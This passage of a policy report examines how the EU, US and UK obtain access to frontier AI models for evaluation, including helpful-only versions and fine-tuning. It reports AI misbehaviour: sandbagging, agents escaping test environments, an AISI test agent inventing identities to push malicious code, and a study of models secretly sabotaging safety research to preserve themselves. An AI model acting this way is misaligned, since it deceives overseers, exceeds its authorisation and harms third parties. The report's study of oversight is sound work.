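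The Commission may carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to act on its behalf. It may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline for providing access, and the fines for failing to provide it.

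None of this specifies which version the Commission gets. An API can connect to a helpful-only model as easily as to the release version. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. That would be a good time to ask which versions of the model exist.

### From the draft to the adopted regulation

Article 92 left the details to an implementing regulation, which is a set of binding rules that the Commission adopts to put a law into practice. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). It adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July, and the regulation entered into force on 10 August.

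The draft listed the possible means of access as APIs, internal access, source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and modify "system state", and all levels of access the provider gives its employees. Every item remained after the consultation, and the main changes were to the conditions around them.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Adopted text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
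| Employee-level access | Last item on the list | An example that the Commission may go beyond |
| Link to the evaluation's purpose | No test of necessity, according to industry critics | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Logs of the Commission's activity | Company may have to "disable and remove" logging | Company may have to "disable" it |
| Company's objections to an expert | No formal procedure | Company may submit reasoned observations |
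| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Versions without safeguards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Uuk (2026) pointed out the omission in the last row while the regulation was still a draft. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked the Commission to state that its powers cover both the model before safety mitigations and the model with its guardrails in place. The Commission didn't add this, probably because it thought the addition unnecessary. The adopted list is expressly open-ended, and companies must open up "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs. A company's lawyers might still argue that the Commission considered the idea and rejected it.

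The final text also forbids "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This rule appears to be new, since neither of the two trade associations that reviewed the draft's access clause in detail objected to it. It clearly covers a classifier that blocks an evaluator's questions. Refusal training is a harder case because it is part of the model rather than a constraint on access to it. The evaluator gets no answer in either case, which favours applying the rule to refusal training too, but a developer could reasonably contest that reading.

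### What employee-level access would mean

If a developer has a helpful-only version of the model that its staff can query, the Commission can ask to query it too. For a capability test, the request would easily meet the condition that access be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

The developer's best reply is that the helpful-only version is not "the general-purpose AI model concerned". The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the company may never have offered this version to anyone. The argument seems weak if the main model is already on the market, because the two versions share nearly all their training and the Code's glossary treats counterparts with few safeguards as part of the same model for risk assessment. The glossary doesn't bind a company that hasn't signed the Code, but it shows a settled use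 of the word "model". The argument is much stronger if the company hasn't released any version of the model.

If a company has no helpful-only version of its model, access equal to its employees' gives the Commission nothing extra, because no employee has such a version either. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires a company to train a new version for an inspection. The Commission could still ask for the existing model with its classifiers off, a checkpoint saved before refusal training, or access to the weights so that its experts can train the refusals away.

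This last route would take more time and skill than querying a ready-made model, so a company that never makes a helpful-only version gains some protection from inspection. The regulation doesn't address this incentive not to make one. The AI Office might use the structured dialogue to persuade the company to do the training itself, but the Office would then have to check how thoroughly the company had done it.

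**The Commission's experts want to fine-tune models.** The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning, but there is a good case that the Commission can demand it. Some of a developer's employees fine-tune models as part of their job, so "all levels of access granted to employees" should include the means to do it. The list of access also includes weights, which supports this reading. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to weight access partly because it would allow evaluators to "fine-tune and repurpose models", but the Commission kept weights on the list.

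The power to "modify the system state during interaction with the model" most naturally covers what a running system holds while it answers, such as its context or internal activity, and not lasting changes to the weights. BSA wanted the word "modify" removed, arguing that Article 92 is "an evaluation power, not an intervention power" and that experts might alter a live model. But experts could fine-tune a separate copy without changing the model customers use.

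The Commission would have to specify the fine-tuning access in its decision, including where the training would run and who would keep the resulting weights. If the company challenged the decision, the outcome would probably depend on whether the evaluation needed fine-tuning. As under the Code, that need would be easier to show for a model that outsiders can already fine-tune.

### The objections and how far the Commission met them

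Industry groups objected that the draft was disproportionate because it offered the Commission every form of access at once. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, wanted any model access to be a last resort, used only after documents had proved insufficient, with API access as the preferred method. BSA wanted a compulsory structured dialogue before every request. PPC Land reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, called employee-level access an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" and instead proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives".

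The Commission adopted the weaker word "appropriate" and left the dialogue optional, as it is in the Act. Its position on last resort is sound at least for investigations of systemic risks, because the Act requires that information be insufficient only when the purpose of an evaluation is to check compliance. The Act also doesn't rank APIs above other means of access. An API-first rule would limit the Commission less than it might seem, because the Commission could still ask for a helpful-only model through the API.

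Uuk argues that evaluators need deeper access because some risks don't show up through an API. He cites METR's description of its own test of OpenAI's o3 model as "not robust to sandbagging". To notice sandbagging, evaluators may need to look at a model's reasoning or internal activity. This is a good reason to include weights and internals on the list, but not to demand them in every evaluation.

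On trade secrets, BSA argued that source code and weights are core proprietary assets that could end up with competitors, and it asked the Commission to delete mandatory source code access. The Commission could hardly have met that request in full, because Article 92 itself names source code and an implementing regulation can't remove it from the Act. Confidentiality duties address the wider concern. Appointed experts must protect sensitive information and maintain appropriate security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them.

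The security objection is that regulators require companies to guard their weights closely but would now make them open up access. BSA suggested controlled API access, joint testing or secure environments that leave the weights in the developer's custody. The adopted text permits all of these but doesn't guarantee any of them, because the Commission sets the conditions.

The dispute over logging is more difficult. The regulation allows the Commission to disable logging, but only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. BSA and CCIA Europe warned that without logs, a company couldn't verify that visitors had used its source code or weights only for the evaluation. CCIA Europe added that switching off logs could conflict with the company's own cybersecurity duty under Article 55 of the Act. Uuk supported the power because a developer that watched the Commission's tests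 could adapt its model to them. Both concerns, misuse and secrecy, are legitimate, and they are most acute when an expert fine-tunes a model without refusals. BSA's proposal of a jointly agreed logging protocol would fit within the regulation's limit and looks like the better default.

The two sides also disagreed about the experts. CCIA Europe wanted companies to be able to object to them, and worried that one expert might test several competitors. Companies may now submit observations, but these lead to dismissal only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't qualify. (The clause on dismissal cites the wrong paragraph for these observations, presumably by mistake.)

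Uuk wanted stricter independence rules eventually, but no restrictions based on past industry ties until August 2028, because so few people are qualified. The Commission chose a more flexible rule. It must consider an expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert must declare any interests, but a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. A stricter rule might have excluded many of the evaluators who know these models best. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, a standing list drawn from one, or a procurement procedure, or it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

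### The price of refusing

Failing to provide access carries the same maximum fine as inadequate safety precautions. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, and a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to Mondaq, the same maximum applies to obstructing an evaluation in other ways, and the breach must be intentional or negligent.

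Obstruction could include handing over the wrong version. But a company that supplied the release version would have a plausible defence if the Commission's decision had asked only for "access to the model", and almost none if it had named the helpful-only version. The Commission can therefore largely make up for the regulation not specifying a version by naming the one it wants in each request.

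Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and consider the company's written reply, which may be up to 50 pages long. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Certain steps, including a request for access, restart that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

Uuk pointed out that the draft mentioned periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses, but neither it nor the Act explained when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be. The adopted text doesn't explain this either. A rich company might therefore prefer a single fine years later to giving the Commission access to its weights now.

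In principle, the Commission can act faster. Before it opens formal proceedings, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A developer's refusal to give access might count as the breach, but the Commission would still need evidence of the risk, which it sought access to obtain. CCIA Europe also argues that the Act allows such measures only against AI systems, not the general-purpose models inside them, and that an implementing regulation can't extend the Commission's powers. The Commission should expect a court challenge if it uses this power against a large developer.

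### What the Commission has done with the power

Since its enforcement powers began in August, the Commission has announced only requests for information, and no request for model access under Article 92. Commissioner Virkkunen said in November that companies had answered the questions sent in August, including those about their use of external experts, and that the AI Office was analysing the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first, but that investigations were possible.

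Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow up the requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines or removal from the market. They argued that the most demanding rules still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

The Commission's right to inspect models may have improved its bargaining position even without being used. In May, before the Commission could compel developers to provide access, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

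Staffing is a practical limit on the Commission's inspections. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the power took effect. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Fine-tuning a frontier model and testing it properly is a lot of work for a small unit, so the appointed experts may do much of it.

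Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers argue the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official answered that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Developers do have some duties before launch, such as notifying the Commission that they are developing one of the most advanced models. But by the official's account, the Commission would struggle to demand a helpful-only version of a model still safely inside the laboratory. Its right to inspect, like the access duty in the Code, is therefore weakest before launch.

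## US government testing agreements

Unlike the European Commission, the US federal government cannot fine a company that refuses access to a model, so its testing of unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. Its main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department.

The public can read only two of the five texts that matter most for these tests.

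| Document | Who tests | Is the text public? | Version mentioned in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024, since renegotiated | CAISI, under its earlier name at first | No, only an announcement | "Major new models" |
| Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | CAISI | No, only an announcement | Developers "frequently provide" models with "reduced or removed safeguards" |
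| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal agencies | Yes | None |
| Framework written under that order, August 2026 | Officials from several agencies | No | Models close to launch, according to press reports |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | Yes | None |

Neither the two public texts nor NIST's two announcements mention fine-tuning.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

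In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then a new body within NIST, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under each, the institute would "receive access to major new models" before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and each company would also research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements.

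The quoted phrase has the same gaps as the invented commitment at the end of the first section: "major" is open to argument, and the phrase does not specify a version. The memoranda may be more precise, but NIST has published only its announcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

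The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and gave it new instructions. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover evaluations before and after launch and joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to reflect the new instructions. NIST didn't name those partners, which presumably include OpenAI and Anthropic, or say whether the new terms gave CAISI more or less access.

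By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that developers had not yet released. The agreements allow experts from other parts of government to take part, and they also support testing in classified environments. Developers may be more willing to hand over a model that does not refuse requests if it will be tested there, but the public is less likely to learn what the testers found.

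### What "frequently provide" means

The May announcement has one sentence about model versions, which says that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards" to help CAISI evaluate national security risks thoroughly.

This describes a practice and doesn't show that anyone is obliged to continue it. NIST says "frequently", so developers may sometimes have provided only the release version, and it doesn't identify the developers. The sentence appeared on the day NIST announced the three new agreements, so it must describe earlier dealings and can't show what Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just promised.

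"Reduced or removed" also covers a wide range, from a model with one classifier switched off to a helpful-only model.

Some accounts of the announcement presented the practice as an obligation. Doolpa (2026), a news site, wrote that the labs "have agreed to provide" variants with reduced or disabled guardrails, and credited the detail to CNBC and Reuters. HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts* (2026) reported that CAISI would get access to the three companies' models, "including versions with safeguards stripped". NIST's wording supports neither claim. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) accurately kept the word "frequently".

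The unpublished agreements may well require developers to give CAISI more than the release version, since agencies and companies often write down what they already do. But unless someone publishes the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that provided only the release version next time had breached its agreement or changed a voluntary practice.

AI companies have no legal obligation to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its influence depends partly on their goodwill, which it seems to have. A civilian tester that can't block a launch suits developers. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that when security officials gained ground in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and other companies spoke to the administration about preserving CAISI's power.

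The Hindustan Times reports that White House officials told CAISI to take down the announcement while they finished an executive order on the subject. Transformer found that the Commerce Department had removed the relevant section of its website in May without explanation. In June, officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. That same month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter praising CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese and American models.

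### The versions CAISI used in its published tests

Publication resumed on 17 July, when CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI ran American models through the same tests for comparison, and had to explain how it had set them up. The report's appendix therefore contains some of the best public evidence about the versions American developers supply.

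CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test called ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8, the patch that fixes the flaw, and up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. The score depends on sixteen milestones, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. CAISI also tested the models on CTF-Archive Diamond, a collection of hacking puzzles.

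| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, milestones reached | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond, puzzles solved | 39.3% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |

CAISI ran these capability tests on versions of the three American models whose developers had disabled the "system-level safeguards" (outer defences such as classifiers). The "model-level safeguards", which include refusal training, stayed active, and CAISI says it tested no version with these removed. The tested versions were therefore closer to Claude Mythos than to a helpful-only model.

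The American models' scores may therefore be too low, because a model that still has its refusal training may decline some tasks. It's hard to know by how much without a helpful-only version for comparison. Refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's score, since CAISI found none in the ten ExploitBench tasks it checked. If the American models did refuse some tasks, their real lead over GLM-5.2 in this test is larger than the table shows.

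A similar error could affect CAISI's charts of progress over time, which combine many tests into one scale. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

On CAISI's scale, a model that gains 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task. In the first section's worked example, the release version scores 18%, or odds of 0.22 to 1, and the helpful-only version scores 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, which is about 6.8 times as high. If all the questions were equally difficult, the two versions would be about 330 points apart (400 × log₁₀(6.8)), even though they have the same knowledge. Switching off the classifiers removes only the part of this error that the classifiers cause.

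CAISI tested the American models' safeguards on the versions available to the public, with the outer defences on. For example, it sent them 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, then tried 30 publicly known tricks for getting round refusals.

CAISI doesn't report fine-tuning any of the models. It accessed the American ones through cloud services, so it could have fine-tuned them only if the developer or host offered that option. It could have fine-tuned GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, because it had downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI acknowledges that people can remove the refusals from such a model, and treats its results as a lower bound on how easily they could misuse it.

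These results come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and they don't show which versions CAISI receives before a launch. A week after the GLM-5.2 report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) again described closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. The practice NIST described in May therefore seems to be real, at least for classifiers.

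### Executive Order 14409 and its missing version

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about defending government computers and critical infrastructure, but section 3 covers testing new models. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026).

Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials. Because the threshold concerns cyber capabilities, a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

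In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model under development is covered and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early.

The 30 days come before the developer's release of the model to those partners, which may happen some time before the public launch. They are also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the wording. The order provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protection during the access, but doesn't specify which version the government should receive.

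This omission could affect which models the framework covers. If the NSA measured a release version that refuses most hacking tasks, a dangerous model might fall below the threshold, and the government would have no reason under the order to ask to examine it more closely. The NSA presumably knows about this problem, and the classified process may address it, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

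The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors of the standard. These centres already hold defence contracts and don't depend on the developers for money. If such a centre could also see the test set-up, it would be well placed to notice if the NSA had scored a model that was refusing the test tasks.

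The government wants access to covered models because of what they can do, so there is a reasonable argument that "access to covered frontier models" should include a version that shows those abilities. But the framework is voluntary, so a developer can decline. Section 3 also rules out reading the order as authority for compulsory licensing or approval before release.

Developers had reason to doubt how voluntary the arrangement was. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export control office gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The office lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to release new models only to partners the government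 had vetted.

A company that has watched this happen may well supply whatever version officials ask for. Such pressure could get evaluators better access than the order does, but that depends on who applies it and what they know to ask for. It also doesn't have to involve the best evaluators. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension, Transformer reports, and its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

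### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit over it

The White House finished the framework at the start of August 2026 and discussed it with leading AI companies on August 4, but decided not to publish it. Public information about it comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the government's 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it.

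Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, rather than what Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, calls "early checkpoints". This is the closest thing to a public statement about model versions under the order. It concerns how far training has progressed and doesn't specify how many safeguards should be active.

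A nearly finished model has probably already been through refusal training, so it is better suited to tests of safeguards and tendencies than to tests of capability. The developer could provide a helpful-only version from the same stage, and nothing in the reports suggests that officials would object. But a company that wanted to provide only the product could say it had done exactly what was requested.

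The framework leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials. Once a developer has published the weights, the government, like anyone else, can download them and remove the safeguards. But the exclusion means the government loses the chance to do this before release, when a finding could still change the developer's plans.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, is trying to obtain the text. On 7 August it sent freedom of information requests to the Treasury, the export control office and two White House offices, asking for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its main argument about secrecy, which is a good one, is that the order classifies only the benchmarking process and that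 officials had already shown the framework to private companies.

The government soon produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. On 15 September, the AI critic Gary Marcus published some of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). They show almost nothing except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. The readable parts don't reveal whether the framework distinguishes between release versions, versions with reduced safeguards and helpful-only models. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer told Marcus that the group would keep pressing its case and expected to agree soon on a schedule for further records.

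The requests cover the framework and a separate government clearinghouse for software flaws, but not CAISI's agreements with the five developers, which might also contain a promise about safeguards. A victory would therefore not require the release of those agreements.

### The White House Accord: an outside evaluator but no specified model

Executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Under the Accord, the companies check themselves and bring in an outsider to review the checks, whereas under the June order the government examines models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a move in the other direction, towards what the president called "self-policing".

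The Accord has four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses those controls too, and a committee of independent board members oversees all three layers. Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no legal requirements.

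The outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. The text also doesn't name a model version, and the outsider may not need one for much of this work. An auditor could read the company's procedures, interview staff and inspect records of past alerts without sending the model a question.

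The controls are supposed to monitor capabilities, and a company that tests for dangerous capabilities only on a model that refuses is not monitoring them well. A more ambitious evaluator could therefore still use the text to ask which version the company tested, and request a helpful-only model to check the results. The company could answer that the Accord provides for an assessment of its controls, not a second round of capability tests. The company would probably prevail, since it chooses the evaluator and agrees the terms.

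Signing the Accord doesn't commit a company to government testing either. Meta and NVIDIA signed it but appear in neither of NIST's announcements. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but isn't one of the Accord's six signatories.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and NIST is working on its own guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, asks for comments on a draft from CAISI, whose name now appears as "CAISSI" to fit the new terminology. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. The choice of version matters here too, because a model that refuses to help will show very little uplift.

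On 3 December administration officials met the six companies and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance.

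The White House statement refers to an external auditor, whereas the Accord also allows an evaluator. The companies are due to hire these auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor that wants access to a particular version will have to negotiate that access in its contract.

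## UK government testing agreements

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on a voluntary basis, as does CAISI, its American counterpart. No British law gives it a right to models, so its access depends on the goodwill of a few companies and, visibly since September 2026, on the US government. The institute has published a good deal about its work with the models but much less about the terms of its access.

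### From the Bletchley pledge to the memoranda

The arrangement dates from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed there to a voluntary scheme that let government institutes test new models before release, The Press and Journal reported. Britain's institute, AISI, had begun such tests by February 2024, according to its blog. It then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, jointly with its American counterpart. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

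During 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed public memoranda with three developers. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more tentative, saying that cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions giving models to the AI Security Institute. It says Google DeepMind will provide "priority technical access to its frontier models" for the memorandum's 36-month term.

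None of the three memoranda names a model version or mentions fine-tuning, and all three are expressly voluntary and not legally binding. Their strongest phrase is "priority technical access". "Priority" presumably means earlier than others, and "technical" suggests more than a chat window. But Google DeepMind could meet that commitment by giving the institute access to the release version a few days before launch.

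The memoranda are separate from the testing agreements. OpenAI's memorandum refers to an "existing partnership" with the institute, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, has written of "long-standing arrangements" to test developers' models. The terms of these arrangements appear to be unpublished. They might well specify model versions, and some might be binding, since each memorandum allows for separate binding agreements.

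In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the kind of early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, declined to say, replying that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### What the institute asked for and what it has received

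In its 2024 post on early lessons, the AI Security Institute asked for a helpful-only model, safeguards that can be switched on and off, and fine-tuning access. It concentrated on testing models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It thought evaluators should ideally test a model again whenever the risk might have changed, for example when the developer connects it to new tools or starts to let customers fine-tune it. Fine-tuning by customers may bring out abilities that the original tests missed, even if the developer hasn't changed the model.

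How long the institute has a model matters almost as much as which version it has. The institute described three tiers of testing: automated tests, which take a few days; fuller tests with manual work, which take one to two weeks; and work with outside experts or human volunteers, which can take several weeks. An evaluator that receives a helpful-only model five days before launch can therefore run little more than the automated tests.

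Some of the clearest evidence about which versions the institute has received comes from tests that went wrong. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 the institute ran 122 cyber tests, and agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

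The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off, which AISI's *Incident Report* describes as "some safety filters disabled". So AISI got one of the things it had asked for, at least for these two models. Neither description establishes that it had a helpful-only model.

Less is documented about fine-tuning. The 2024 post lists it among the methods the institute used to explore what models can do, but doesn't name any model. The institute also used that post to ask developers for fine-tuning access, so it probably didn't have as much as it wanted. In October 2026 it reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models may not withstand fine-tuning, but anyone can fine-tune those models. It is unclear whether any company has let the institute fine-tune a closed frontier model.

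### A capability test with safeguards off

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Corporate, management and research systems are separate, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated software protects the individual machines. The designers deliberately built a route through each of their earlier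 networks, but not through this one.

Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details. It had to take control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can often use in place of the password. The model received no guidance beyond this goal.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
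|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. A model that succeeds in twelve runs out of twelve may still sometimes fail. If its true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of twelve straight successes would be under 5%. Even a 78% success rate would be alarming at $168 an attempt.

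Several features of the test made the task easier than a real attack. A mistake in the router's set-up let the models directly reach protected internal systems that they should have had to break through other defences to reach. No security team was watching or responding. The institute had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. However, the institute thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results, and that the models can probably do more than they did in the test.

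The tested models also lacked the safeguards against cyberattacks that their public versions have, which isn't a flaw in a capability test. OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the launched model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This leaves unclear whether the tested versions still had their refusal training.

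Whether the tested versions still had their refusal training hardly matters for the two Astra models. They broke into the network despite anything they might have refused along the way, and a helpful-only version could not have improved on a perfect score, though it might have been quicker. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. If Sol still had its refusal training, some of its failures could have been refusals, which would make the improvement from Sol to Astra look larger than it was. Testing a helpful-only version of Sol would rule out this possibility.

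The result is a poor guide to how easily a criminal could misuse the version of Astra that OpenAI sells. It is a better guide to the threat from open-weight models. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cited the institute's estimate that these models are four to six months behind the frontier. He expects some of them to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027.

### A test of whether models would sabotage research

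In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly undermine safety research. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a snapshot of Opus 4.5 from before its release. While designing the scenarios, they had also worked with a checkpoint from before that snapshot. Anthropic let them read its models' full chains of thought, but they didn't have GPT-5's.

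Each scenario specified four things: the purpose of the research, the task, whether the model under test was also the one being changed, and whether it was working alone or with a user. One combination would have the model write training examples to make its own successor less inclined to preserve itself. A model that objected could deliberately write bad examples without saying so. Another model, Sonnet 4.5, played the user and made up the results of the tested model's actions. If the tested model refused or seemed suspicious, Sonnet 4.5 could go back and try a different approach.

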